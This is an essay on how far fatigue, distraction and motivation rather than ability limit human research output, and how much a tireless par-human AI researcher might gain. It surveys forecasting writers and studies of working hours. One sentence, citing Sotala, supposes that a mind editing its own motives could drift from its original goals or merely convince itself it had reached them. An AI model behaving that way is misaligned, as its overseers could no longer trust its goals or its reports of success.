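# How much of human research output is limited by attention and motivation rather than ability

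## The argument that a tireless machine would out-research its human equals

Researchers produce findings, proofs, methods and designs, and how much they produce depends on more than talent. They sleep, get tired, drift off to other thoughts, lose interest in projects, and give much of the working week to teaching, meetings and paperwork. Their output is therefore limited both because some problems are too hard for them and because they spend only part of their time on the ones they could solve.

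People who forecast artificial intelligence care about how much attention and motivation, rather than ability, limit human research. Suppose engineers build a machine that is no better at research than a good human researcher, but that never sleeps, tires or gets bored. It would be worth several researchers if tiredness, distraction and flagging interest keep people from achieving most of what they could, but roughly one if ability is the main limit.

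That number affects estimates of when AI systems will start to speed up AI research itself. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a podcast interview from June 2023, Patel asked Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, about the timing. Shulman suggested looking for the point at which machines contribute about as much as people do, so that a field with 10,000 researchers gets the results it would have got with 20,000. If the machines match those researchers hour for hour, and only hours matter, then doubling the workforce takes 10,000 machines working 40 hours a week, or about 2,400 working all 168.

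### Terms and statistics

*Ability* is what a person can achieve in research when rested, focused and trying. It includes knowledge, skill and judgment about which problems to attack. *Attention* is the share of working time spent thinking about the task. *Motivation* is whatever determines which problem a person picks, how hard they work on it and how long they last before giving up. In practice, the three affect one another. A bored researcher's mind wanders, and someone who stays interested in one subject for twenty years learns a great deal about it, so their past motivation adds to their present ability.

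A *focused research hour* is an hour that a rested researcher spends on task, doing research itself. An hour in a budget meeting does not count, nor does an hour at the bench after a sleepless night.

A *par-human system* is an AI system whose best hour of research work equals the best hour of a given human researcher, at the same speed. The standard is the best hour because an average hour would include the human's fatigue and distraction, so a machine could meet it by matching a tired person. Real systems will not fit this definition neatly. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, expect the first system that reaches the human median on most cognitive tasks to be superhuman at many of them already. The definition is still useful because it holds ability constant while everything else varies.

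Much of the evidence comes from psychology and economics, where three statistics are common. A *correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Its square is the *share of variance explained*, the fraction of the variation in one quantity that the other predicts. If motivation and output had a correlation of 0.3, motivation would predict 9% of the variation in output between people. An *effect size* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around their average. At an effect size of 0.5, if scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher group scores higher than about 69% of the lower group.

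### Where the argument comes from

An early version of the argument concerned whole brain emulations, which are hypothetical software copies of particular human brains, accurate enough to behave as the original people would. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) is mainly about why groups of such copies might come to act as one organism, but part of its explanation concerns productivity. An emulated researcher has only the original's ability, so Shulman attributed the potential gain in output to the gap between a person's peak and average productivity. This gap "could be very large", since productivity varies with fatigue, recent distractions and boredom, and people stop working when they sleep.

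An operator could close the gap by saving the emulation's state regularly and finding the moment at which it worked best. For each short job, the operator would run a fresh copy of that saved state, then delete it to free the computing power for the next job. For jobs that take longer than the peak lasts, a copy would first learn what the job requires, the operator would save a new snapshot, and copies of that snapshot would do the rest in short pieces. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. That gain would come only once, though, and he expected more from experiments on how best to educate the copies, because those improvements accumulate.

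I would not put much weight on "severalfold" as a figure for research.

The studies cited for this argument include one on rest breaks for computer workers and one on medical errors after very long shifts. Both kinds of work differ from research, where people largely choose their own hours and one good idea can matter more than a month of steady work.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, extended the point from emulations to all digital minds. People suffer from procrastination, boredom, mental fatigue and burnout, and a mind without these troubles would have a clear advantage. Sotala treats this as a form of self-improvement, in which a machine changes its own motivation. An emulation could use Shulman's snapshots or edit out the neural effects of boredom, while an AI built from scratch might never have boredom at all. Sotala also warns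 that a mind that alters its own motives may become worse at pursuing its original goals, or may merely make itself believe that it has reached them. A further worry for research is that boredom may be useful, since it is one of the things that gets people to drop a line of work that is going nowhere.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* treats fatigue as a matter of hardware, noting that microprocessors, unlike brains, do not tire after a few hours of work. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. The comparison is correct, but it does not show that a machine would keep making progress on research, because a chip can run perfectly for a week while the program on it repeats itself or strays from the problem.

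The economist Robin Hanson describes an economy of emulations, or "ems", in *The Age of Em* (2016). Short-lived copies called spurs start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire by its close, often after a task of about an hour. Spurs do most of the work in this economy and cut its cost by a factor of two or three, which is roughly what one would expect from paying for only the eight to twelve working hours in a day. In a talk with the same title as the book, Hanson gives the example of a plumber who remembers twenty years of two-hour workdays. Each day a thousand copies each did one two-hour job, and only one of them carried on to the next day. The plumber remembers a life of leisure, even though the copies together spent over 99% of their time working.

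But a spur's experience disappears with it, and Hanson counts the lost chance to learn as a disadvantage. Spurs suit research less well than plumbing, because a plumber loses little by forgetting one leak, while a researcher who forgets the day's work may lose most of its value unless good notes preserve it.

By the 2020s, people were applying the same reasoning to AI systems rather than emulations. In the 2023 interview with Patel, Shulman said that machines could work four times as long as people, and that they stay on task better than all but the most motivated humans. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a 2024 interview, puts the yearly total at 8,760 hours for a machine that takes no sleep, time off, schooling, retirement or leisure. At $100 an hour, that is nearly a million dollars' worth of labour.

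That calculation includes the machine's longer hours but not its better focus, since a wage of $100 pays for an ordinary hour, daydreaming included. It also values the last hour of the year the same as the first, which is reasonable for work that can be bought by the hour but much less obviously so for research. Schooling and retirement matter when comparing whole lifetimes, but not when comparing a machine with a scientist who already has a job.

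Other authors group stamina with speed and focus. Voss and Jovanović (2023), in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, list all three in a single line, imagining artificial researchers "toiling away" around the clock, "much faster and with better concentration", and free of distractions such as family, vacations and hobbies.

The DeepMind report has a table of the advantages of digital over biological intelligence, and neither stamina nor motivation is in it. Genewein and colleagues list six:

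- input and output speed
- internal processing speed
- working memory and memorization
- the ability to move between computers
- lossless copying
- high-bandwidth sharing of experience

The omission is probably weak evidence of how much they think stamina matters, because the table covers only advantages that grow with more computing power. Tirelessness isn't one of them, since a system that already runs day and night gets no extra hours from a faster chip. Lossless copying, however, includes the ability to back up and restore a mind at will, which Shulman's 2010 scheme relied on.

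### The four premises

These writings contain the parts of an argument about research, which one can put together as follows:

1. Human researchers supply few focused research hours.
2. Those hours produce most of their output.
3. A par-human system could supply such hours without pause.
4. Extra focused hours turn into extra output at a good rate.

If all four premises hold, a system with the same ability as a human researcher would produce several times as much research. Each premise rests on a different kind of evidence.

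Measuring how researchers spend their time can show whether they work few focused hours. Time diaries and workload surveys record how they divide the week between research and other duties. In other studies, people are interrupted at random moments and report what they are thinking about, which gives some idea of how much working time goes to the task.

Showing that the focused hours produce most of the output is harder, because nobody can watch an idea form. Researchers can get some evidence by keeping people awake, giving them a stimulant or paying them more, and measuring how their performance changes. But such experiments mostly use tasks that last minutes or hours, while a research project can last years. On a rival view, good ideas often come during a walk, in idle conversation or after a night's sleep. If that is right, some of the time that looks lost contributes to the research,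 and a machine that skipped it would need a substitute.

To establish that a machine can work without pause, researchers have to test AI systems, because studies of humans cannot show it. This means having the systems work on research tasks for a long time and checking whether their work in the fiftieth hour is as good as in the first.

Doubling a researcher's hours might double their output, or it might add much less, because experiments take time to run, colleagues take time to reply, and a sensible researcher tries the most promising ideas first. Comparisons between people who work longer and shorter weeks may understate what extra rested hours would add, because people are usually tired during their extra hours. They may also overstate it, because people whose work is going well tend to choose to do more of it.

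A single false premise can defeat the argument. For example, if extra hours add almost nothing to research output, it doesn't matter how few of them people work.

### Stamina and focus apart from speed, numbers and intelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5* summarizes: a mind that thinks faster than a human, a large collective of minds, and a mind that is better in quality. Each could make a machine out-produce a human researcher, and each is distinct from stamina. The par-human comparison excludes all three by matching one person with one machine that thinks at human speed and whose best hour is no better than the human's. The remaining differences are the number of hours the machine works (stamina) and the share of those hours that match its best (focus). Shulman's factor of four covers only stamina.

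Four machines working 40 hours a week supply nearly as many hours as one machine that never stops, but the two are interchangeable only when the work can be divided. Four people cannot always finish a proof in a quarter of the time, since each step may depend on the one before, whereas one person who could work through the night would finish it sooner. Thinking faster also gets research done sooner, but it doesn't shorten the wait for an experiment to finish. Working without sleep removes the delay after the experiment ends, because the machine can read the result at three in the morning and start the next one.

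The distinction also helps avoid double counting. A forecaster who starts from the world's stock of AI chips and assumes they run day and night has already included the machine's longer week, so multiplying the result by four for tirelessness would count those hours again.

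## What it means for output to be limited by attention, motivation or ability

A factor limits a researcher's output to the extent that output would rise if only that factor improved. That possible rise is the factor's *headroom*. If a chemist with the same talent, hours and equipment would produce 30% more by never drifting off task, attention has a headroom of 30% for that chemist. Nobody can observe headroom directly, because it compares what a person did with what the same person would have done under other conditions.

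### A formula for research output

A simple formula keeps the factors apart:

*output = A × (H × s × f × q)^b*

- *A* is ability.
- *H* is the number of hours worked in a week.
- *s* is the share of those hours that goes to research rather than teaching, administration and other duties.
- *f* is the share of research time spent on task.
- *q* is the quality of an hour compared with a rested one. If a tired hour yields three quarters of what a rested hour does, *q* is 0.75.
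- *b* is the return to hours.

Multiplying the four terms in brackets gives the number of focused research hours in a week, with tired hours counted as less than full hours. Doubling those hours doubles output when *b* is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 when *b* is 0.5. Doubling ability, *A*, always doubles output because the exponent does not apply to it.

Motivation has no separate variable because it affects output through the others. People who care about a project tend to work longer, turn down other duties and get distracted less. Half-hearted work lowers *q*, since ability means what someone achieves when trying.

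The formula treats an hour gained by daydreaming less as equal to an hour gained by spending less time on committees. It also holds ability fixed, although people learn from the hours they put in, so it suits a period of months better than a whole career. Output has to be measured in a way that makes "twice as much" meaningful, such as problems solved rather than points on a rating scale. The physicist William Shockley used a product of factors in the 1950s to explain why a few scientists publish far more than their colleagues, but the formula here is mainly for considering what one person could gain.

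### Variance is not headroom

How much a factor matters can be very different from how much of the variation between people it explains. If everyone sleeps eight hours a night, sleep explains none of the variation between researchers, but it still takes up a third of everyone's day.

Two imaginary researchers, Ana and Ben, each work 50 hours a week, spend half of that on research, stay on task for 80% of their research time and work at 75% of their rested quality. Each supplies 50 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 15 focused hours a week. Ana's ability is 3 and Ben's is 1. If *b* is 1, Ana produces 45 units of research a week and Ben produces 15.

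Ability explains the whole difference between them, and a study that correlated focus with output would find nothing, because Ana and Ben are equally distracted. But look at what each would gain from a change:

| Change | Output if *b* = 1 | Output if *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always on task | +25% | +12% |
| Always rested | +33% | +15% |
| Both | +67% | +29% |
| Both, and no duties except research | +233% | +83% |

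The gains are the same for both researchers. Perfect focus and perfect rest together would increase output by more than 25% plus 33%, because the rested hours would also be free of daydreaming.

Focus can also explain all of the difference between two people's output without limiting either of them much. Suppose Ana and Ben have the same ability, but Ana is on task 95% of the time and Ben 90%. Perfect focus would add only about 5% to Ana's output and 11% to Ben's.

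Comparing attention with ability also requires deciding how far each could rise. Nobody can be on task more than 100% of the time, and a week has 168 hours. Ability has no such ceiling, so its room for improvement depends on the level chosen for comparison. Raising Ben to Ana's level would triple his output, so ability limits him more than distraction and tiredness combined. If Ana is already the best in her field, there is no human example of what more ability would do for her. This difficulty doesn't arise for a par-human system, because its *A* equals the researcher's.

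### Whether ability and motivation multiply or add

The formula multiplies ability by effort. Adding them instead would change the argument for a tireless machine, because stamina and focus would then raise an abler person's output by a smaller percentage. Suppose perfect focus and rest gave everyone 10 extra units a week. Ben's output would rise from 15 to 25, or 67%, but Ana's would rise from 45 to 55, or only 22%.

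Psychologists have studied this in employees, trainees and laboratory volunteers. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability*, pooled studies that had measured ability, motivation and performance. These studies measured ability with objective tests, and motivation with questionnaires about striving for achievement or with measures of effort such as time spent on a task. None of the publications reported the statistics needed to test whether performance depends on ability multiplied by motivation, so the team requested raw data or new analyses from the original researchers. Each analysis covered 40 to 55 samples and 8,507 to 11,283 people.

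If performance is the product of ability and motivation, the two should interact, with effort doing more for able people than for less able ones. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found little sign of this. Of the variation in performance that their model explained, ability accounted for 60.1%, motivation for 30.5% and their interaction for 9.4%, so about 91% was additive. That figure covers training and laboratory tasks as well as job performance, though the abstract presents it as a result for job performance. For job performance alone, the additive share was 83%. The model explained only about a third of the total variation.

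The method fits an additive model first, then measures how much adding a product term improves the prediction. Vancouver, Carlson and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Moderated Multiple Regression*, argued that this gives the additive model credit for everything that either model could explain. They simulated 1,000 cases in which two traits each had an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the outcome was exactly their product. The additive model still explained 98% of the variation in the outcome.

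A result of 91% additive is compatible with output being an exact product of ability and motivation. If ability is 0.5 + *a* and motivation is 0.5 + *m*, where *a* and *m* are deviations from the average, their product is 0.25 + 0.5*a* + 0.5*m* + *am*. Only the last term is an interaction, and it is small because it multiplies two small numbers. With standard deviations a fifth of the average, its variance is 0.0001, against 0.005 for the two additive terms together. With standard deviations half the average, the interaction would still account for only 11% of the variance.

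In *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects*, Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues defended their conclusion by arguing that a purely multiplicative effect is what remains of the product of ability and motivation after removing their separate effects. Under that definition, a purely multiplicative effect would mean that more ability makes unmotivated workers perform worse, which is hard to believe. This is a fair point about their definition, but it doesn't apply to the output formula, which is a plain product of positive numbers. In that formula, more ability always increases output, and increases it more when the person works more hours.

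The reply also applied the test that Vancouver's team preferred, which is only whether the product term is statistically significant. Of 69 analyses, 7 had a significant interaction, and 5 of those went in the expected direction. The low count is weak evidence against an interaction, because most of the studies would have missed one as small as an exact product would produce. The average sample had 215 people, enough to detect an interaction that adds 5 percentage points to the variation explained. The additive model explained about 10% in these data, so an exact product like the simulated one would have added only about 0.2 points.

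Better evidence that ability and motivation add comes from comparing people with low and high motivation. In the simulated data, the effect of one trait is 50% larger when the other is one standard deviation above average than when it is one below. In the 2018 meta-analysis, the corresponding slope rose only from 0.22 to 0.25, and in about a quarter of the individual analyses it fell noticeably. In *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades*, Cucina, Byle and Burtnick (2025) similarly found that among about 35,900 American graduates, the effect of ability on grades rose from 0.19 for less conscientious students to 0.21 for more conscientious ones. On the scales these studies used, ability and motivation seem to nearly add. The main reason a product could still look like a sum is that motivation may vary little among people who keep a job, since those with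 none tend to quit or get fired.

### Ratings and real output

Most studies of job performance rely on supervisors' ratings, and the effects of ability and effort may add on a rating scale even if they multiply in real output. For example, a supervisor might use a logarithmic scale, giving one extra point each time output doubles. A researcher who solves two problems a year gets a 2, one who solves four gets a 3, and one who solves eight gets a 4. If high ability doubles output and high effort doubles it again, each adds one point to the rating. But high effort adds two solved problems a year for the less able researcher and four for the more able one.

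Rohrer and Arslan warn in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that interactions in general can appear or disappear depending on the choice of scale. Geneticists have the same problem when they test whether a gene's effect depends on the environment. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* explains that any nonlinear rescaling of an additive outcome creates interactions, given enough data. Interactions that survive every rescaling include cases where a factor helps in one setting and harms in another. Nobody expects ability or effort to reverse its effect this way, so a rating scale cannot settle how the two combine in research.

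If ratings were hiding a multiplicative effect of ability and motivation, the interaction between the two should be larger on objective measures such as sales or test scores. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found the opposite. The interaction made up 4.5% of the explained variation on objective measures and 17.9% on ratings. But many of the objective scores came from laboratory tasks, and scores on short tasks can also have a ceiling.

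The case for multiplying ability by working time, rather than adding them, doesn't depend on questionnaires. Someone who spends no time on research produces none, however able they are, and someone who works twice as fast gets twice as much out of the same hour. It is uncertain whether the tenth hour yields as much as the first, and *b* accounts for this.

### How well ability tests predict performance

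A weak link between ability and performance might suggest that ability is a minor limit. Industrial psychologists long put the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51, a figure from a 1998 review. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett et al., 2023) found an average correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after statistical corrections, in studies from this century covering 153 samples and 40,740 people. Squaring 0.51 and 0.22 gives the share of the variation in performance that test scores predict, which falls from 26% to about 5%.

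The figure is hard to apply to scientists, partly because of *restriction of range*. When an employer selects for a trait, the trait varies less among the people hired than among applicants, which weakens its correlation with performance. If ability correlates with performance at 0.5 among applicants, and hiring on ability halves its spread, the correlation among those hired falls to about 0.28. Scientists have gone through many rounds of such selection, from school exams to doctoral programmes and job committees.

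Researchers disagree about how much to correct for this. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier reviewers overcorrected by taking the amount of restriction from studies of job applicants and applying it to studies of current staff. Studies of current staff make up about 80% of the total, and Sackett, Zhang and colleagues expect restriction in them to be small. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, a commentary on their earlier estimates, objects both to leaving out the correction and to ignoring how complex the jobs are. The second objection matters here because research is among the most complex jobs. The 2018 meta-analysis found that job complexity made no difference to the interaction between ability and motivation, but that is a separate question from how much ability matters.

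Noisy ratings also weaken the correlation. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues report that measures of job performance have an average reliability of 0.46 for managers and 0.61 for other staff, where 1 means no measurement error. At a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.21 would appear as 0.16. Research is probably harder to rate than most work, because its value may take years to show and luck plays a large part.

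The tests also measure only part of *A*, because they cover general reasoning but not knowledge of the field or judgment about problems. Tests of job knowledge and samples of the actual work tend to predict performance better than tests of general ability do.

The distinction between *maximum* and *typical* performance fits the formula closely. Maximum performance is what people achieve when making their best effort, while typical performance is their average over a long period. As an example of maximum performance, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues describe American soldiers in the 1980s who did tasks such as repairing a broken radio while a trained observer ticked off each step. Most people try hard when they are watched for a short time, so effort varies less and ability matters more. The 2018 meta-analysis shows the same pattern. In an additive model, ability accounted for 83% of the explained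 variation in training and 71% in laboratory tasks, but only 50% in ordinary jobs, and motivation accounted for the rest.

These results support keeping *A* separate from the terms for effort and focus, but they don't show how much output could be gained by improving either. In a department where everyone was equally able, ability would not correlate with output, yet doubling everyone's ability would still double the department's output.

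### Hard cases

A mathematician may abandon a proof because they have lost interest or because they have run out of ideas, so persistence can depend on ability as well as motivation, though Van Iddekinge and colleagues classify it as motivation. Raising only the mathematician's willingness to continue, say with a large prize, would show which was the limit. It was motivation if they return to the problem and make progress, but ability if they spend another month on variations of an approach that has already failed. Knowing when to give up is also part of ability, because it is a judgment about the problem.

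The choice of problem can likewise be limited by ability or motivation. Some researchers work on minor questions because they lack the skill to recognise better ones. Others know what the important question is but choose a safer one that will yield a paper before their contract ends. To tell these cases apart, one could ask a researcher, with nothing at stake, to rank ten problems by importance and by the chance of solving them. If the ranking is good but the researcher works on the problem they ranked ninth, the limit is motivation, or the incentives that shape it. A scientist who works hard on a problem they know to be trivial has high values for every term in the formula but still produces little of value, so the formula will understate what better motivation could add.

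A clinical attention disorder such as ADHD is harder to classify, because trying does not reliably produce focus. If the disorder makes focused hours rarer but no worse, it lowers *f* and not *A*, because *A* describes only the focused hours. This differs from everyday language, in which a person who cannot concentrate lacks an ability. If the disorder also weakens working memory during the best hours, that part counts as a loss of ability. A par-human system matched to the best hour of a researcher with such a disorder would have a larger advantage over them than over an equally able colleague who concentrates easily.

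Limits are also hard to classify because a limit of attention can become a limit of ability over time. A student who misses much of what teachers say will know less ten years later. Restoring their concentration as an adult would raise *f* at once, but they would need years to learn what they missed.

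## Hours spent on research and the return to working longer

Professors at large American research universities work about 50 hours a week and spend a little under 20 of them on research. Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023), in *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*, describe the survey behind these figures. They took the 158 American institutions with the largest research budgets, collected professors' email addresses from the institutions' websites, and wrote to a random half of the list, 130,785 people, between October 2022 and March 2023. The 4,357 professors who completed the survey expected to work 49.1 hours a week on average, divided roughly as follows:

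| Activity | Share of working time | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Research, including supervising others | 37% | 18 |
| Teaching | 27% | 13 |
| Administration | 16% | 8 |
| Raising funds | 9% | 4 |
| Clinical work | 4% | 2 |
| Other | 7% | 3 |

Other papers based on the survey leave out slightly different respondents, so their figures vary a little. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) puts research at 39% of a 49.9-hour week, or about 19.5 hours. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) reports an average of 18.5 hours and a median of 17.4. Hours vary far more between individual professors than between these papers. The standard deviation is 9.6 hours, so it is fairly ordinary for a professor to do as little as 9 hours of research a week or as much as 28.

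Only 3.3% of the people who received the email completed the survey, and the busiest professors may be the least likely to answer. Myers and colleagues compared respondents with everyone they had invited and found that publications, citations and grants differed by only a few percent, though medical schools were under-represented. They also assigned incentives and reminders at random. Myers and Tham report that about 1.9% of people responded with neither, and about 4.5% with both incentives and two reminders. If people who answer only after prodding resemble those who answer at once, non-respondents are probably similar too. Bertolotti and colleagues found no sign of bias when they applied this test to questions about trading salary for funding, but that result may not hold for hours worked.

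The hours are also forecasts, because the survey asked professors how they expected to spend their time over the next five years, to smooth out unusual semesters. Respondents seem to have reported their pay honestly, since their answers correlate at 0.75 with public salary records, but people know their salary much better than they know how much time they spend on tasks like email.

Professors are also not typical of all researchers. Myers and colleagues cite National Science Foundation figures showing that in 2021, 42% of American scientists and engineers with doctorates worked in education and 37% worked for companies. Company researchers rarely teach, so they probably spend more than 39% of their week on research, though they also have meetings and reports. A comparison that assumes every human researcher does 20 hours of research a week would therefore make the machine look better than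 it should, especially in industries where companies do most of the research.

### Which of the other hours are waste

Some of the 18 to 20 hours are not the professor's own research, because the category includes supervising others. An hour spent helping a doctoral student with a failed experiment may well lead to a paper, but through the student's work. That hour counts if a professor's output includes everything the lab produces. It mostly doesn't count when comparing one human mind with one machine, and the professor's own research time is then shorter than the survey figure.

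Some of the time outside the research category still helps research. Writing a grant proposal forces a scientist to work out what to do next and sometimes to run preliminary experiments. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2024) cites a 2018 survey in which American scientists estimated that 38% of the time they spent on federal proposals contributed directly to their scholarship. Counting that part of fundraising as research would raise the research share of a professor's week only from about 38% to 41%.

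Myers also compared 2,640 professors who raise funds. Those who planned to spend more time on fundraising did not plan significantly less research, once he allowed for the funding they expected and their other duties. But professors with 10% more teaching and administrative duties planned about 2.8% less research time.

At the sample's averages of 24 hours of other duties and 19.5 hours of research, one more hour of duties goes with only about 14 minutes less research. The other 46 minutes presumably come from evenings and weekends. If the relationship is causal, relieving a professor of an hour of committee work would add only about a quarter of an hour of research, and the rest would become time off. A machine can work without time off, so all of an hour it saves on administration can go to research.

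Some of that administration is unavoidable, though, because someone has to choose which colleagues to hire, which projects to pay for and which results to trust. If machines did the research, people or machines would still have to allocate computing power and check findings, and those hours would not count as research, just as a professor's administrative hours don't.

### Longer hours in factories and call centres

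Economists have better evidence on the effects of longer hours for workers whose output is easy to count. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reanalyses records that British government investigators collected in munitions factories during the First World War. The main data are 122 weekly observations of four groups of workers in one factory, mostly women, who worked between 24 and 72.5 hours a week. Most earned piece rates, so the wage sheets recorded their output. Their hours varied with holidays, illness, shortages of material and the army's demand for shells. Since the workers did not usually choose their hours, the data largely avoid the problem that people tend to work more when their work is going well.

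Up to about 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, until output peaked at around 63 hours. A 70-hour week produced about as much as a 56-hour week. The exponent relating output to hours was 1.00 below 49 hours and 0.17 above, so above 49 hours, working 10% longer raised output by only about 1.7%. Over the whole range, the exponent was 0.79. For the same total hours, a week with Sunday work produced about 10% less than a week without it.

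Pencavel also analysed 43 women who cut the ends off heavy shell forgings, which was considered the hardest operation in shell-making. Their weeks ranged from 25 to 63 hours, and output rose with hours to the power of 0.90, with no clear drop in the longest weeks. Most of them worked 45 hours or less, so this result agrees with the first data set. Within a shift, hourly output rose for the first four to six hours and then declined, but even the last hour of a 10½-hour shift added a good deal of output.

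There are few observations above 60 hours, so the exact peak is uncertain. The data probably also understate the harm from long weeks, because workers who fell ill from overwork dropped out of the figures. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, considers another problem, that a long week may leave workers too little time to recover before the next one. If so, a single long week would look better than a permanent schedule of them.

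The decline can begin at much shorter hours. *Working Hours and Productivity* (Collewet and Sauermann, 2017) followed 332 call-centre agents whose employer set their schedules centrally. The agents averaged under five hours a day, yet took longer over each call on days when they worked more. The estimate implies that output rises with hours worked to the power of about 0.89.

None of these exponents is quite the *b* of the output formula, which applies only after tired hours have been discounted. The drop beyond 49 hours a week is probably mostly due to tiredness, so 0.17 is a poor guide to what a machine that doesn't tire would gain from a longer week. The exponent of 1.00 at shorter hours can't be assumed to hold for research, because research can have diminishing returns even when nobody is tired, whereas a rested worker makes the thousandth shell as quickly as the first.

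### Evidence from researchers themselves

Bertolotti and colleagues give the most direct figures for research, though they had to assume a good deal to get them. In their model, a professor's output is

*output = α × B^γ × R^(1−γ)*

where *B* is funding, *R* is research time, and *α* is how productive the professor is. They infer each professor's γ from how much salary he or she would give up for more funding or fewer duties. For about 80% of professors, γ lies between 0.2 and 0.6. If funding stays fixed, the exponent on time is 1 − γ, or 0.4 to 0.8, and doubling research time raises output by 32% to 74%. The exponent on funding is highest in chemistry and engineering and lowest in the social sciences, so an extra hour does more for an economist than for a chemist who has run out of reagents.

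The model's weak point is its assumption that the two exponents add up to one, meaning that doubling both time and money doubles output. The survey answers determine only how that total is split between them. If the true total were 0.8 or 1.2, the exponent on time could be lower or higher than these figures. The answers also reflect professors' beliefs about their productivity, which nobody compared with what they produced when working different numbers of hours. Still, the model captures the important point that a machine working nine times as long as a professor gains less if its experimental budget stays the same than if the budget grows too.

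Comparing professors with one another gives only limited evidence about whether working longer raises output. Myers and colleagues counted each professor's publications per year and per research hour, and the two measures correlate at 0.69. This imperfect correlation doesn't show that some professors are prolific because they have more time, since dividing by hours would change the ranking even if hours had no effect on output.

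Tenure is more informative because it changes how professors spend their time. Publications tend to fall after tenure, and Myers and colleagues found that administrative work jumps at about the same point. Over the first ten years after tenure, more teaching, administration and other duties can account for about 80% of the decline in time spent on research and fundraising. The researchers suggest that professors may publish as much per hour as before but have fewer hours for research, although a common explanation is that professors with secure jobs stop trying. Constant output per hour would fit a *b* not far below 1. However, the survey compares different people at different career stages, and tenure also changes what professors work on. Older professors write more books, which a count of articles would miss.

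Outside events that change how much time researchers have would be better evidence, but they are hard to interpret. When schools closed in 2020, parents of young children lost research time that many of their colleagues kept. Yet much of what they published that year came from earlier work, so the effect on output would appear only gradually. These parents were also interrupted more often, and a parent who works in twenty-minute stretches has a lower *f* and *q* as well as a lower *H*.

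Sabbaticals and teaching relief can instead make the return to longer hours look too large. Universities often give them to people who apply with a plan, and a professor may apply when a book is nearly finished. The leave may also bring travel and new collaborators, so a burst of papers afterwards would not be due to the extra hours alone. A convincing experiment would assign teaching relief by lottery, record everyone's research hours before and after, and follow their output for several years.

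### The four-hour limit

If nobody could do useful creative work for more than four hours a day, giving researchers more time would achieve little. G. H. Hardy used to say that four hours of creative work a day was about the limit for a mathematician, according to C. P. Snow's foreword to Hardy's *A Mathematician's Apology*. Hardy's longtime collaborator J. E. Littlewood recommended four hours, or at most five, with regular breaks. Henri Poincaré did mathematics from ten until noon and from five until seven. Charles Darwin worked for two morning sessions of about an hour and a half each and another hour in the late afternoon, according to his son Francis.

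The claim is still popular. In *It's hard to do difficult creative work for more than a few*, Matuschak reports that he manages about three hours of demanding creative work on most days and four or five at best, but eight or nine hours of programming. His note collects similar remarks from others. The psychologist Anders Ericsson and colleagues wrote that nearly all writers schedule three to four hours each morning. The investor Paul Graham says he can do the harder kinds of writing and programming for about five hours, but could work all the time when he was running a startup.

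These are reports of habits, mostly from successful people who could choose their own hours. They show that one can do excellent work in four hours a day, but not that a fifth hour would have produced nothing, because people may stop when work becomes unpleasant, well before it becomes useless. They also cover only the most demanding part of the day. Poincaré read journals in the evening, and Darwin, who was ill for much of his adult life, spent part of the rest of the day on letters. Both activities would count as research in the survey of professors.

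Four hours a day for five days makes 20 hours a week, close to the research time American professors report. This is probably a coincidence, since professors also have 30 hours of other work and the survey didn't ask how much of their research time was creative.

How much a machine would gain from working longer depends more on why people stop than on how many hours they manage. If people stop because they are tired, a machine could carry on. The novelist Neal Stephenson, whom Matuschak quotes, stops for a different reason. He writes for a couple of hours each morning and spends the rest of the day on unrelated projects so that "some kind of background process" can prepare the next day's material. If good ideas need that kind of delay, a tireless machine would gain less from working straight through.

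### Van Zelst and Kerr's survey of 194 scientists

People who argue that scientists should work shorter hours sometimes cite a survey published in 1951, *Some Correlates of Technical and Scientific Productivity*. Van Zelst and Kerr sent a questionnaire to all 467 scientific and technical staff at the Illinois Institute of Technology and the Armour Research Foundation, and 194 replied. Productivity seemed to be highest among respondents who spent 10 to 20 hours a week at the workplace.

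But the respondents also worked at home. The median respondent spent 43.5 hours a week at the workplace and did another 4.2 hours of job-related work at home on a typical workday, which comes to about 64 hours over a five-day week. The paper's table of averages gives lower figures of 37.8 hours a week at work and 3.0 hours a day at home, or about 53 hours in total. Productivity rose with work at home up to 3.5 hours a day and then fell. The paper never adds the two kinds of hours together, so it doesn't show whether the most productive people worked 30 hours a week or 60. Van Zelst and Kerr warn that those who were rarely on campus probably did much of their creative work elsewhere.

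Another problem is that the study compared current working hours with output over a whole career. Output was the number of publications plus five points for each invention, because the group had about five times as many publications as inventions. A professor who wrote sixty papers in his thirties and forties and now comes in two days a week would count as highly productive on 16 hours. Van Zelst and Kerr say the pattern holds when they control for age, but that doesn't rule out successful people earning lighter schedules.

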